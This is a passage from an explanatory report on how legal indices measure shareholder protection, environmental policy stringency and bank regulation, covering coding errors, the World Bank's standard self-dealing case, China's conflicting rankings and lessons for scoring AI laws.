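The gap between common and civil law shrank from 1.58 points to 0.31, which is too small to distinguish from chance with this many countries. Nearly all the change came from civil-law countries, because the original coders had not given them points for rules they did have. Another reading of the definitions, chosen to keep the United States' score at 5, gave the two groups averages of 4.38 and 4.37.

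Not all of the published findings that depended on the index held up. Its correlation with stock market size disappeared, as did a well-known result that emerging markets with weak shareholder protection suffered deeper currency falls in the Asian crisis of 1997. A finding that countries with stronger investor rights direct capital to growing industries more efficiently mostly held up.

Spamann wrote that the original finding on ownership could not be replicated, which is a little too strong. In the original sample of 39 countries, the corrected index gives almost the same result as the old one. Each extra point is associated with ownership that is about four percentage points less concentrated. When Uruguay and Venezuela are added to the sample and the measure of creditors' rights is updated, the relationship stays statistically significant with the original scores but not with the corrected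 ones. The finding does appear in the corrected data, but it is weak support for a general theory because such small changes remove its significance.

### Where the errors came from

Many of the wrong scores would have been defensible on their own, but coders gave different scores to countries with the same rule.

For cumulative voting, for example, Finland scored 0 and the United States scored 1, although neither provided it as the normal rule and both allowed a company to adopt it in its charter. For the United States, the coders used the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. The score depended on whether the law "allows" cumulative voting, which could refer to three kinds of rule. A *mandatory* rule applies whatever the company wants, a *default* rule applies unless the company opts out, and an *optional* rule applies only if the company opts in. Both countries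 should have received the same score, either 1 if optional rules count or 0 if they don't. Spamann counted default rules but not optional ones, because few public companies depart from the default.

AI laws have the same ambiguity. California requires outside testing only of developers that have promised it. On the item "the law provides for third-party evaluation", a coder could fairly score California either 0 or 1, as long as any other jurisdiction with the same arrangement gets the same score.

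Other errors involved exceptions. Austria and Germany had almost identically worded provisions giving existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, subject to some exceptions, but only Austria got the point. The definition did not specify how many exceptions a rule could have and still earn the point, so the coders had no common standard to apply.

Some scores rested on misreadings of the law. La Porta and colleagues thought Delaware set no minimum shareholding for calling an extraordinary meeting, but Delaware gave shareholders no right to call one unless the charter did. The worst item was the one on oppressed minorities. Forty-four of the 46 countries met its definition, but the original index gave the point to only 24. Perhaps the coders had tried to judge whether the remedy worked well in practice, but the definition didn't include that, and a single 0 or 1 could hardly have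 captured it.

Practice can also mislead a coder in the other direction. German companies used to block shares before meetings and American companies did not, so Germany scored 0 and the United States 1, even though the law in both countries permitted blocking without requiring it. An investor might not care whether a protection comes from law or habit, but researchers testing whether *law* affects markets need to score the law itself.

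Researchers who code only from statutes can also miss rules made by courts. Siems and Deakin give an example from securities law, where Germany's supreme court allowed investors to sue directors who had defrauded them. No provision specifically said they could, so a search of the German code would have missed this right.

Asking lawyers is not enough to prevent these mistakes. Two other economists, Pagano and Volpin, had earlier sent experts a form that showed the 1998 definitions with the 1998 scores already filled in, and asked whether the answers had since changed. The experts pointed out eight errors, far fewer than Spamann found. According to Spamann, each expert read the vague definition in whatever way made the existing score correct. Coders checking an existing dataset should therefore read the law and the definition before they see the old score.

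Small choices about thresholds also mattered. The index gave a country a point if shareholders needed 10 percent of the shares or less to call a meeting, and 10 percent was the median requirement. Spamann's *On the Insignificance and/or Endogeneity* (2006) tested the equally reasonable choice of giving the point only to countries with a requirement below 10 percent. In a revised version of the index, this change was enough to remove the remaining significant difference between common and civil law.

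That revision came from three of the original economists and Simeon Djankov, who accepted most of Spamann's corrections but also changed some of the definitions. Common-law countries again came out ahead. Under the new definition, a country loses the point on share blocking only if its law explicitly permits blocking. Germany scored 0 because its law mentioned the practice, while Delaware scored 1 because it permitted blocking through a general freedom to write charters. Spamann objects that this measures a statute's wording rather than what companies may do. The score on the new item for oppressed minorities depends on whether shareholders can challenge decisions that are "unfair, prejudicial, oppressive, or abusive", but those words are not explained. English courts have at times read such words so narrowly that the remedy hardly mattered for public companies.

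### More variables and finer scores

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for Business Research thought the original index's choice of rules was a deeper fault than its inconsistent scoring. The six rules were mostly ones that American lawyers would think of. Siems and Deakin call this "hidden benchmarking", because the score measures how closely a country resembles the United States. They cite a German scholar, Berndt, who replaced two of the rules with ones he considered more important, on authorised capital and share repurchases, and found that Germany then scored higher than the United States.

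Lele and Siems (2006), in *Shareholder Protection*, built a new index of 60 variables for France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, covering each year from 1970 to 2005. Coders could give scores between 0 and 1. One variable measured shareholders' power over changes to a company's capital. The United Kingdom scored ½ through the 1970s, when shareholders had to approve altering or reducing capital, and 1 from 1980, when a new Companies Act also gave them a say over issuing shares. A coder limited to 0 and 1 would have had to ignore the earlier protections or miss the reform.

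The Cambridge team also looked for *functional equivalents*, which are different legal devices that serve the same purpose. Britain protects minority shareholders in takeovers largely through a code that the financial industry wrote for itself. The United States has no such code but gets some of the same protection from securities law, directors' duties and shareholder lawsuits. An index would miss the British rules if it counted only takeover statutes, and the American ones if it counted only takeover codes. Coders therefore counted self-regulatory codes that companies follow in practice, along with important court decisions.

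This is an improvement, but it combines a rule's legal force and its content in one number. Some corporate governance codes let a company "comply or explain", meaning it can lawfully ignore a rule if it publishes a reason. A lower score shows that such a rule is weaker, but a reader who sees ½ can't tell whether it means a binding rule with a narrow scope or a broad rule that companies may decline to follow. In AI law, California's statute and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice could get the same score for different reasons. Scoring force and content in separate columns avoids this problem.

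On the 60-variable index, the United States had the weakest shareholder protection of the five countries, and Germany was among the strongest. For a wider comparison, Siems (2007), in *Shareholder Protection Around the World ("Leximetric II")*, cut the list to ten variables and coded twenty countries. This index placed the United States, but not Germany, in the top five in 2005. The same research group, using similar methods, reversed the order of the two countries by changing which rules it counted.

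Buchanan, Chai and Deakin (2014) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Legal Institutions and Institutional Change* that the long index had one set of rules protecting shareholders against the board and another protecting small shareholders against a dominant owner. Civil-law countries, where dominant owners are common, have historically been strong on the second kind. The short index concentrates on protection against the board. Its designers took its variables from international standards such as the OECD's principles of corporate governance, because they wanted to test whether countries were moving towards that model. The choice was sensible for that purpose, but as a general measure of shareholder protection, the short index has some of the same bias as the index it replaced, though its designers are open about this.

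Totals also hide differences between laws, and finer scoring doesn't fix this. The United States and France both scored 7.25 out of 10 in 2005, even though their rules differed. Siems therefore compared countries variable by variable, subtracting one country's score from the other's, ignoring the sign, and adding up the results. If country A scores 1 and 0 on two variables and country B scores 0 and 1, their totals are equal but the distance between them is 2, the largest possible. Researchers need this distance to tell whether laws are converging.

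With yearly data, researchers could test whether legal changes came before or after market growth. The results so far have given little support to the original theory. Deakin, Sarkar and Siems (2017) found only weak and equivocal evidence, across 28 economies, that stronger shareholder rights led to larger or busier stock markets, and some evidence that these rights reduced the number of listed companies. They may have done so by encouraging takeovers, which remove companies from the market.

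Most Cambridge scores reflect a consensus among the legal researchers who designed the protocols, so they still depend on those researchers' judgement. Deakin, Armour and Siems published codebooks (*Centre for Business Research, Cambridge*) that give the legal source for every score, so an outsider can check any of them.

### One transaction, many countries

Djankov, La Porta and colleagues tried another fix. They described one suspicious transaction to lawyers in 72 countries and asked what the law would do about it, rather than whether the country had a certain rule. They used the answers to build the anti-self-dealing index (*self-dealing* is when insiders use their control of a company to enrich themselves). The World Bank adopted the method for its *Doing Business* reports, which it has since discontinued.

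China Justice Observer's *How Chinese Laws Protect Minority Investors* (2020) describes the Bank's version of the case. Mr. James owns 60 percent of a listed company, Buyer, and 90 percent of another company, Seller. He sits on Buyer's five-member board and appointed two of its other members. James proposes that Buyer purchase Seller's unused fleet of trucks for a tenth of Buyer's assets, which is more than the trucks' market value. Everyone gives the required approvals and makes the required disclosures, the deal goes through, and Buyer loses money. Small shareholders then sue.

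The lawyers answer specific questions about this case, such as whether James is liable for the loss. A country scores 0 if he isn't liable, or is liable only for fraud, bad faith or gross negligence. It scores 1 if he is liable for negligence or for having influenced the approval, and 2 if he is liable simply because the deal was unfair to the other shareholders. The lawyers also say who must approve the deal, what the company has to disclose and what evidence the plaintiffs can obtain.

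The method has an advantage over a list of rules because it picks up functional equivalents without the coder having to think of them in advance. A lawyer in one country may answer from the company code and a lawyer in another from court decisions, but both assume the same facts. The same approach would suit AI incidents, such as a break-in by an unreleased model.

On this measure, common-law countries again protect investors better than civil-law ones, and the scores correlate strongly with stock market size. This is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge finding that civil-law systems have historically been strong at protecting small shareholders from dominant owners, because the truck deal involves a dominant owner. The number of rules a country has on a subject does not determine whether James gets to keep the money.

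The standard case covers only one kind of abuse, and its fixed facts can produce odd results. The lawyers are also predicting what a court would decide, which may differ from what happens to real plaintiffs. By 2014 the World Bank had decided that one transaction was too narrow. Its *Protecting minority investors* describes adding twenty components to the existing eighteen, including whether the law bars a chief executive from also chairing the board and whether shareholders can dismiss directors early. Most of the new components measure whether a rule exists, so the index combined the standard case with the kind of checklist it had been designed to improve on.

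### China near the top, and 119th

China is a good test of whether these indices measure what they are meant to. *Shareholder Protection in China from a Numerical Comparative Law Perspective* (Yeung and Huang, 2019) points out that two respected projects reached nearly opposite conclusions about the country's shareholder protection. In the Cambridge data, China improved more than any other country between 1990 and 2013 and ended above the United Kingdom and the United States. Soon afterwards, the World Bank's index ranked it 119th of 190 economies.

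The Cambridge figures come from *Disappearing Paradigms in Shareholder Protection* (Katelouzou and Siems 2015), which extended the ten-variable index to thirty countries. China's score rose from 0 in 1990 to 7.85 in 2013, tied with Russia for the highest. Much of the rise came from a 2005 company law with three provisions that each match a variable in the index almost exactly. The law required shareholders to approve large sales of assets, let holders of 3 percent of shares put items on the agenda of a general meeting, and let holders of 1 percent sue directors on the company's behalf.

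The Bank's index gave much more weight to what happens after James's truck deal, and Chinese law scored badly on that part. Chinese listing rules require a shareholder with a conflict of interest to abstain from the vote. The Bank reasoned that James, having abstained, had not used his influence to push the deal through and so could not be liable. It gave China 0 on his liability and another 0 on whether he must pay damages, since there was nothing to pay damages for. China therefore lost points on two questions about what happens after a deal because of a rule that protects small shareholders before it. Adding the two zeros also counted one legal gap twice.

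The same index gave China the maximum score for disclosure. A researcher who looked only at whether investors learn about such deals would have ranked China among the best in the world.

Much of the contradiction arises because the two projects covered different content, but they also disagreed about one point of law. Katelouzou and Siems list removal of directors "without cause" among the protections that the 2005 law introduced. According to China Justice Observer, the Bank gave China no credit for this in its 2018 and 2019 reports because it understood that shareholders needed a substantial reason or a specific triggering event. The Bank relied on the securities regulator's guidelines for company charters as well as on the company law, which may explain the difference. Settling this kind of disagreement requires someone to check the legal texts and decide whether a reason was necessary,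 which a weighting formula can't do.

The indexes also cover different numbers of countries, thirty in one and 190 in the other. This makes the ranks look further apart than they would in a common sample, but it can't explain why China ranks above Britain on one index and below the median on the other.

Chinese officials then studied the Bank's questions and changed the rules. Caixin Global's *Supreme Court Moves to Protect Minority Holder Rights* (2019) reports that the country's highest court issued a new interpretation of company law after China scored zero in a World Bank rating on safeguards for minority investors. Directors could no longer avoid liability for self-dealing by following the proper procedure, so China gained points on both the liability and the damages questions. Other changes set a deadline for paying dividends, generally stopped subsidiaries from buying their parent's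 shares, and made clear that shareholders could remove directors early. China ranked 28th in the 2020 report, up 91 places in two years and ahead of the United States, France and Japan.

Some of these reforms probably helped investors, but the rise in rank doesn't measure how much, because officials had chosen the reforms to match the questions. An AI index that governments cared about would have the same problem. The easiest way for a ministry to improve its score would be to copy the codebook's wording into a statute.

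Neither project measured whether Chinese shareholders could win in court, which matters because copying a rule is much easier than building courts that apply it. Siems had already warned that China's high score and Switzerland's low one did not mean that shareholders were safer in China. Katelouzou and Siems compared their scores with the World Bank's ratings for the rule of law and found no positive correlation in either 1996 or 2012. China and Russia scored highest on the text of their laws but were rated poorly for legal effectiveness throughout.

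The two numbers for China can therefore both be reasonable as narrow measures, but it is a mistake to call both of them "shareholder protection". One measures how far China's company law matched an international model of shareholder rights, and the other mostly measures whether small shareholders had a legal remedy against a particular kind of deal.

### Can rules be added together?

Many comparative lawyers think that better coding can't fix the method, because a rule's effect depends on the rules around it. A right to sue directors helps shareholders a great deal where lawyers work for a share of the winnings, but very little where a losing shareholder must pay everyone's costs. If an index gives one point for the right to sue and another for a favorable rule on costs, a country with only one of them gets half the points for a protection that may not work at all.

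Siems and Deakin describe the traditional alternative, in which a comparative lawyer starts from a problem, such as how to stop owners from looting a company, and asks how each society deals with it. The answer may lie in a statute, in court practice, or in something outside the law, such as a stock exchange's reputation. On this view, a coder who begins with a list of rules has already assumed that the answer lies in those rules. Totals across many areas of law are even worse. Siems and Deakin note that Taiwan, Tonga, Slovakia and Saudi Arabia once ranked next to each other in the World Bank's overall ranking for ease of doing business, and doubt that this reveals anything about their legal systems.

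Some researchers accept most of the criticism of these indices but still defend measurement. They argue that claims about whether law affects economies need evidence from many countries, and that the sensible response to bad numbers is to produce better ones. Spamann, a leading critic of the original index, also expected the practice of quantifying law to outlast it. Siems and Deakin cite a 60-variable index of labour law whose results agreed with surveys of lawyers and industrial relations practitioners, so coding legal texts can at least sometimes produce the same results as asking the people who work with them.

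One proposed solution is to weight each rule by how much it matters in each country. This answers the lawyers' objection in principle, but the person setting the weights would already need to know how the rules work together in every country, and could produce almost any ranking by adjusting them. A list of separate scores, with a note on which rules depend on which others, keeps more information and makes fewer assumptions.

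Buchanan and colleagues defend leximetrics but think it should not be used alone. Their example is Japan, which the ten-variable index places in the top fifth of countries. Much of Japan's modern company law came from the United States after the Second World War. In the early 2000s, activist hedge funds bought large stakes in cash-rich Japanese companies and demanded higher dividends, a strategy that had worked in America. Investors and commentators expected it to work in Japan because shareholders had similar legal rights in both countries, but Japanese corporate practice mostly did not move towards the American model. The researchers had to interview the people involved to find out why.

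## What do environmental stringency indices measure, and what do they miss?

Environmental rules look easier to score than company law because many of them already contain a number. A carbon tax is set in dollars per tonne, and a limit on a power station's emissions in milligrams per cubic metre. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses such numbers in its widely used Environmental Policy Stringency index, which scores 40 countries for every year from 1990 to 2020. Botta and Koźluk created the index in 2014, and Tobias Kruse and three colleagues revised it in 2022 in *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries*.

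### From a tax rate to a score

The index uses thirteen policy instruments in three groups. Each group has its own sub-index, and the overall index is the average of the three.

| Sub-index | Instruments | Share of the overall index |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based | Price of carbon permits; taxes on CO2, nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides and diesel; required share of renewable electricity | 1/18 each |
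| Non-market | Limits on nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides and particles from a large new coal-fired power station; limit on sulphur in diesel | 1/12 each |
| Technology support | Public spending on low-carbon energy research; price support for solar power and for wind power | 1/6 for research, 1/12 each for solar and wind |

Each instrument gets a score from 0 to 6 for each country and year, and 0 means that the country has no such policy. To set the other scores, Kruse and colleagues ranked the values by strictness across every country and year in which the policy existed. Values above the 90th percentile score 6. They divided the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles into five equal steps. For the required share of renewable electricity, the 10th percentile is 2 percent and the 90th is 17 percent, so each step is 3 percentage points. A country that requires 12 percent scores 4.

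For carbon taxes, the boundaries between scores fall at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 per tonne. If a country introduces its first carbon tax at $35, its score on this instrument rises from 0 to 4. The market-based sub-index is the average of six scores, so it rises by 4/6, or 0.67. The overall index rises by a third of that, or 0.22 points. If the country later raises the tax to $45, the index gains another 0.06. An increase from $55 to $150 would add nothing, because any tax above $50 already scores 6.

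Emission limits work the same way, except that a lower number is stricter. A country that allows new coal plants to emit 200 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre scores 5, and would need to lower the limit to 143 to score 6. A new limit that scores 4 adds 0.33 to the overall index, and research spending that scores 4 adds 0.67, three times as much as the carbon tax. These contributions are larger because fewer instruments share those sub-indices, not because anyone judged research to be three times as important as a carbon tax.

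Four of the instruments have a few extreme values, so the index uses the 25th and 75th percentiles for them. For taxes on nitrogen oxides, this means that every tax above $278 per tonne scores 6, although the 90th percentile is $4,755. A country that charges $300 therefore gets the same score as one that charges about sixteen times as much.

The scores for taxes and carbon permits also don't account for how much of a country's pollution the policy covers or which industries it exempts. A $60 carbon tax that exempts all heavy industry scores 6, while a $35 tax on nearly every source of emissions scores 4, because the score is based on the tax rate.

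Some scores can change when the law doesn't. The EU's carbon market began with a pilot phase in which governments issued more permits than companies needed. Companies couldn't keep the spare permits for the next phase, so the price fell to zero in 2007 and the score fell with it. That drop is defensible, since a cap that constrains nobody isn't strict. The diesel score is harder to defend, because it divides the tax by the pre-tax price of diesel. A tax of 40 cents on diesel that costs $1.00 before tax scores 3, but if the oil price drops and the diesel costs 60 cents, the same tax scores 6.

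Kruse and colleagues could not find about 15 percent of the values and used rules to fill them in. For instance, if the data on a tax or an emission limit start in 1998, they assumed that the country had no such policy before then. This is probably right in most cases, because governments announce new taxes. But a user who sees a 0 can't tell whether anyone confirmed that the policy was absent.

### The 2022 revision and the newer climate database

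The 2014 version had only two sub-indices, market-based and non-market. It counted guaranteed prices for renewable electricity as market-based, and research subsidies as non-market, alongside emission limits. The revision moved the guaranteed prices and research subsidies into the new sub-index for technology support. It also dropped deposit-refund schemes and energy-efficiency certificates, two of the original fifteen instruments. The data on deposit-refund schemes showed only whether a country had one, and weren't very reliable. So few countries used energy-efficiency certificates that almost all would have scored 0.

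Counting technology support affects what the index shows about recent policy. The average OECD country's score rose from 1.30 in 2000 to 2.78 in 2010, but only to 3.09 in 2020. Much of this slowdown comes from technology support, which fell after 2011 as governments spent a smaller share of GDP on research and began replacing guaranteed prices with auctions. Without that sub-index, the average keeps rising. A subsidy requires nothing of the company that receives it, so it fits a measure of government effort better than a measure of strictness.

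The OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies* still lists 2022 as the index's latest update and 2020 as its last year of data. For climate policy, though, the OECD has built a larger database, which Nachtigall, Lutz and colleagues (2024) present in *The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework*. In early 2025 the database covered 56 policies in 50 countries. Later that year, the OECD's *The Climate Action Monitor 2025* used it to report that the number and stringency of climate policies had grown by only 1 percent in 2024.

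*The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework* (2025), the OECD's guide to the database, explains that policies are scored from 0 to 10. The strictest tenth of all observed values gets 10, the next tenth gets 9, and so on. The OECD set the boundaries using data up to 2022 and has fixed them for some years, because recalculating them every year could lower a country's past scores when other countries became stricter. A policy that a country either has or doesn't have gets 10 as soon as it exists, the same score as a carbon tax in the top tenth.

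The guide warns that a score of 10 doesn't mean a policy is effective or sufficient to meet the country's climate targets. A high carbon tax in a rich country may achieve less than a low one in an emerging economy that still has many cheap ways to cut emissions. The OECD's page on the older index loosely calls it "a tool to evaluate the effectiveness of environmental policy". Researchers can use the index to test whether stricter policies reduce emissions, but the score doesn't measure effectiveness.

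### Four obstacles that more data would not remove

Brunel and Levinson argue that measuring stringency involves four conceptual obstacles, which they call multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage. Researchers often treat measuring stringency as a problem of collecting enough data.

*Multidimensionality* means that governments regulate many pollutants in many ways, so a country can be strict on one pollutant and lax on another. Some researchers have used the lead content of petrol to represent environmental regulation as a whole, but a government can ban leaded petrol and still let coal plants emit unlimited sulphur. The OECD index covers thirteen instruments but still omits water, waste and farming. Omitting farming matters most for countries such as New Zealand and Brazil, where farms produce a large share of emissions.

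Pollution and the rules that limit it affect each other, a problem called *simultaneity*. Levinson gives the example of Los Angeles, which had both the most polluted air and the toughest emission standards in the United States. Someone comparing cities at a single date could wrongly conclude that strict standards make the air dirtier.

*Industrial composition* distorts comparisons of what companies spend on pollution control. In 1994, this spending equaled about 6 percent of manufacturers' output in Louisiana and 0.5 percent in Nevada. Much of the gap arose because polluting industries made up more of Louisiana's manufacturing, and these industries would have had high costs under either state's rules.

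*Capital vintage* refers to the age of factories and equipment. As *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* explains, rules under the US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to install costly pollution controls but exempted existing plants until their owners made "major modifications". The same law therefore cost less in a place with old plants. It also gave owners a reason not to modernise, and the paper finds that they invested less in vulnerable old plants when the authorities enforced the rule more strictly. The OECD index misses these effects because its limits for power stations are those for newly built plants. Two countries can both score 6 even if one lets its old plants run without controls.

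### Measuring costs and emissions

Instead of scoring policies, researchers can ask companies what they spend on pollution control. The US Census Bureau surveyed manufacturers about these costs in almost every year from 1977 to 1994. Unlike a score based on legal texts, the answers reflect the rules as officials apply them. But companies find it hard to say how much of the price of a new machine was for pollution control, so Levinson used only their running costs. A survey also reaches only the factories that are still open. If a rule is so strict that the dirtiest factories close, average spending could fall.

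Levinson adjusted the survey results for industrial composition. The adjusted index compares what a state's manufacturers spent with what they would have spent if each industry had paid the national average for that industry:

S* = P ÷ Σ (Yᵢ × cᵢ)

P is the state's actual spending, Yᵢ is the output of industry i in that state, and cᵢ is what that industry spends nationally per dollar of output. A value above 1 means companies spend more than the state's mix of industries would predict.

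Suppose chemical companies nationally spend 3 cents per dollar of output on pollution control and electronics companies spend half a cent. State A produces $40 billion of chemicals and $60 billion of electronics, so its expected spending is $1.5 billion. State B produces $10 billion of chemicals and $90 billion of electronics, so its expected spending is $0.75 billion. If A actually spends $1.2 billion and B spends $0.9 billion, A looks stricter on the raw figures. The adjusted score divides actual spending by expected spending, which gives 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so B ranks as stricter.

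Real rankings changed in the same way. Among the 48 states that Levinson ranked, New Jersey, which had many polluting industries, fell from 20th to 34th, and Oregon, which had cleaner industries, rose from 24th to 12th.

The industry adjustment is rough because its categories are broad. "Pulp and paper" includes both pulp mills, which pollute heavily, and companies that assemble envelopes. The figures for small states also fluctuate. Rhode Island ranked 42nd in 1986 and 4th in 1988, a change Levinson attributes mostly to sampling error and the state's small size. Levinson also built an index from confidential data on individual factories. Its correlation with the industry-adjusted index for 1988 was only 0.19, although both were meant to measure how costly each state was for similar companies.

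Levinson used the adjusted index to test whether strict rules keep investors away. Foreign manufacturers appeared to invest more in states where compliance costs were higher. This effect disappeared when Levinson examined changes within each state over time. For the chemical industry it became negative, and a typical increase in the index was associated with about 6 percent less foreign investment. The first result probably arose because states with strict rules also tended to have other features that attracted investors.

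Another approach infers stringency from emissions. In the working paper *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, Brunel and Levinson proposed a measure that can be calculated separately for each pollutant. It divides a country's predicted emissions per dollar of output by its actual emissions per dollar. The prediction assumes that each of the country's industries pollutes at the world average rate for that industry, so a high value means that the country pollutes less than its mix of industries would suggest. The measure reflects enforcement and doesn't require a survey, but it also counts anything else that lowers emissions as strict regulation. Sweden ranked first on the CO2 version among the nineteen countries that Galeotti and colleagues compared, but it would probably have scored well even with lax laws, because it gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric and nuclear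 power.

Economists can also estimate a *shadow price*, which is the amount a company would save if the rules let it pollute a little more. If one extra tonne of sulphur emissions would save a steelworks $200 in one country and $50 in another, the first country's rules are more restrictive for that steelworks. A shadow price combines the effects of taxes, limits and enforcement in one figure with a clear meaning. But researchers must infer it from a statistical model of how companies use energy and other inputs, so a mistake in the model can look like a difference in law. Detailed company data are also scarce outside rich countries.

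### How far the measures agree

The correlations below come from Galeotti and colleagues' country rankings and from a paper by Kruse and colleagues. The second paper used the revised index and more countries, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Measure compared with the OECD index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of the fifteen original instruments a country had, 1995–2009 | 0.73 |
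| World Economic Forum score for energy regulation and environmental treaties, 2019 | 0.58 |
| Yale index of environmental performance, 2020 | 0.54 |
| Companies' spending on pollution control, 1995–2009 | 0.35 |
| CO2 emissions compared with those predicted from industries (high means clean), 1995–2009 | 0.28 |
| OECD survey of burdens that environmental policy places on business, 2018 | 0.22 |
| Average tax on energy, 1995–2009 | 0.14 |

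The closest match is with a simple count of policies from the same data, so scoring each tax and limit made only a moderate difference to how countries rank over a long period. Scoring matters more for measuring changes over time. The price of an EU carbon permit rose from under €5 to €80 between 2005 and 2022, but a count of policies would show no change after the market opened.

Kruse and colleagues interpret the low correlation between strictness and business burdens as a sign that strict policies needn't harm the economy. The survey offers little support for that conclusion, because it covers permit procedures, rules that favour existing firms, and whether governments evaluate the economic effects of their policies, but not what companies spend on reducing emissions.

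Agreement between indices can also be misleading. Levinson compared five ratings of US states, based mostly on the work of environmental organisations. The ratings correlated positively with one another (0.35 to 0.89) but negatively with industry-adjusted costs (−0.19 to −0.37). Some included air and water quality, so a state lost points for bad pollution even if its rules were strict. One was the voting record of each state's members of Congress on national environmental bills, and another included that record as a component. The ratings probably agreed because they all reflected how green a state seemed, which has little to do with what its rules cost a factory.

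No single measure is best for every purpose. *Measuring Environmental Action and Economic Performance in Developing Countries* (Scrieciu, 2015) recommends using several, prioritizing those of specific legal rules and of enforcement. Collecting both is especially important in poorer countries, where institutional barriers often hinder the implementation of policies that look good as written.

### What carries over to AI law

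Few AI duties come with a number that researchers could rank, as the OECD does with taxes. Reporting deadlines and maximum fines do, but a duty to evaluate a model or reduce its risks has no natural unit, so researchers have to sort such duties into categories. The rule in the OECD's climate database would be a poor guide for this. If every evaluation duty scored 10 just for existing, a law that required a company to describe its testing plans could score the same as one that required independent tests before release.

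Training-compute thresholds are the closest AI equivalent of an emission limit. The EU's threshold is lower than California's, so it covers more models. A carbon tax rate shows how much a law requires of the companies that pay it, though not how many pay. A compute threshold helps show which companies a law covers, but not what they have to do. For example, California and South Korea use the same threshold but impose quite different duties. A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper, so a law's coverage can change without an amendment, much as the price of a carbon permit can.

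The OECD's percentile method would fail even for compute, because the four regimes compared earlier have only two different thresholds between them, while the revised index has 1,240 combinations of country and year. Percentiles also give the top score to whichever country is strictest at the time. If only one country required any outside testing, even a very weak requirement would set the top of the scale. A score for AI law therefore needs a written description of each point that does not depend on what other countries have done.

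Capital vintage is probably a smaller problem for AI than for power stations, because developers replace models much sooner than utilities replace plants. Models with public weights are an exception, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it, and a law that covers only new releases doesn't apply to existing copies. Simultaneity is a more serious problem. Places with many AI developers have more reason to regulate them and more opportunity for something to go wrong, so a simple comparison could show more incidents where the law is stricter.

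Industrial composition may be the hardest of the four to handle. A country with no frontier developers can adopt very strict rules at little cost to its own companies, and an index based on the text of its laws would rank it near the top. Levinson's adjustment can't correct this, because it divides actual compliance spending by expected compliance spending, and both would be zero. Foreign developers might face real costs if the law also covers models sold from abroad, but they could leave a small market instead.

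A better method would be to estimate what each law would cost the same hypothetical developer, much as the World Bank asked lawyers in every country about the same truck deal. The developer might have $2 billion in revenue and offer one model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, in every jurisdiction. Researchers could separately record how many real developers each law binds today.

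## What do comparisons of financial regulation show about rules and their effects?

A bank that takes too many risks can harm people who never dealt with it, including people in other countries. Governments have therefore spent decades comparing their banking rules. Much of this work concerns *capital*, roughly the money that a bank's owners stand to lose. If a bank lends €100 and €8 of it came from its owners, the bank can lose €8 on those loans before depositors lose anything.

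### Asking regulators about their own rules

In the late 1990s, the World Bank asked the economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine to build the first database of bank regulation around the world. Their questionnaire had more than 300 questions, and regulators in 118 countries answered it, mostly in 1999. Four rounds have followed. The latest ended in 2019 and covers 160 jurisdictions, but its figures are for 2011 to 2016, according to the World Bank's *About the Survey*.

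*Bank Regulation and Supervision in 180 Countries from 1999 to 2011* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2013) combines the answers from the first four rounds into more than 52 indices. Three of them appear below.

| Index | Range | Some of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital regulation | 0–10 | Does the required capital rise with a bank's credit risk? Must banks deduct unrealised losses? Can owners put in borrowed money? (Here "no" earns the point.) |
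| Official supervisory power | 0–14 | Can the supervisor suspend dividends, replace directors or declare a bank insolvent? |
| Private monitoring | 0–12 | Must certified auditors check the accounts? Are directors liable for misleading information? Do international agencies rate all ten of the largest banks? |

Most answers count as 1 or 0, and the simplest index adds them up. A country's score rises by three points if its supervisor can suspend dividends, bonuses and management fees, but by one if the supervisor can suspend only dividends.

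Barth and colleagues describe the capital index as covering how much capital banks must hold, but none of its questions is about the minimum requirement. If a country raised its requirement from 8 to 12 percent and changed nothing else, its score would stay the same. The index mostly measures how carefully a country defines and checks capital.

In an earlier paper, *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, Barth, Caprio and Levine (2002) used the first survey to test which rules help. They compared rules in 107 countries with banks' lending, costs, profit margins and bad loans, and with whether the country had suffered a major banking crisis. Countries with stricter capital rules had fewer bad loans, but the link with crises was not robust. Supervisory power had no clear link with lending, efficiency, bad loans or crises, but countries that scored high on private monitoring had more lending, lower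 margins and fewer bad loans.

However, private monitoring had no significant link with crises either. According to the paper's summary, private monitoring promotes stability, but the result on bad loans fits that claim better than the result on crises does. The result on crises is the most relevant to catastrophic AI risk, since a rule that improves ordinary performance may do little to prevent a rare disaster.

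Generous deposit insurance, which repays savers when a bank fails, was linked to crises. In theory, it encourages banks to take risks, and strict capital rules or powerful supervisors should offset this. Barth and colleagues found no evidence that either did. An index that added a point for strong supervisors and subtracted one for generous insurance would assume that one offsets the other, which the data do not support.

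None of this proves that supervision is useless, because simultaneity is a problem here too. The rules in the data date mostly from 1999, while the crises happened in the late 1980s and the 1990s, so some governments may have strengthened supervision in response to a crisis. In *Rethinking Bank Regulation*, a review of the economists' later book, Feldman (2006) points out that corrupt governments might produce both bad supervision and banking crises. The economists used statistical methods to reduce these problems. For limits on what banks may do, they also checked older records and found that few countries had changed their rules after a crisis. Feldman still thought the findings needed significant caveats.

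Feldman also objected that the survey records "rules on the books rather than actual practices", and doubted whether all the summary indices made sense. A supervisor that can remove directors scores the point even if it has never done so, or lacks the staff to find out when it should. Such power can also do harm. Barth and colleagues report from their later work that, in countries with weak democratic institutions, stronger supervisors were associated with more corruption in bank lending. An AI regulator that can ban a model would score the same point whether it used the power against dangerous models or against a minister's competitors.

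Relying on regulators to describe their own rules causes further errors. Officials from the same country sometimes gave conflicting answers. In 2007, China reported that government-owned banks held slightly less than 70 percent of bank assets, but it had counted only the four largest banks, and the full figure exceeded 90 percent. Barth and colleagues looked for countries that gave the same answer in three of the four rounds and a different one in the other, then checked official documents to see whether the law had really changed. This can catch a mistake made in one round, but not one that a regulator repeats every time.

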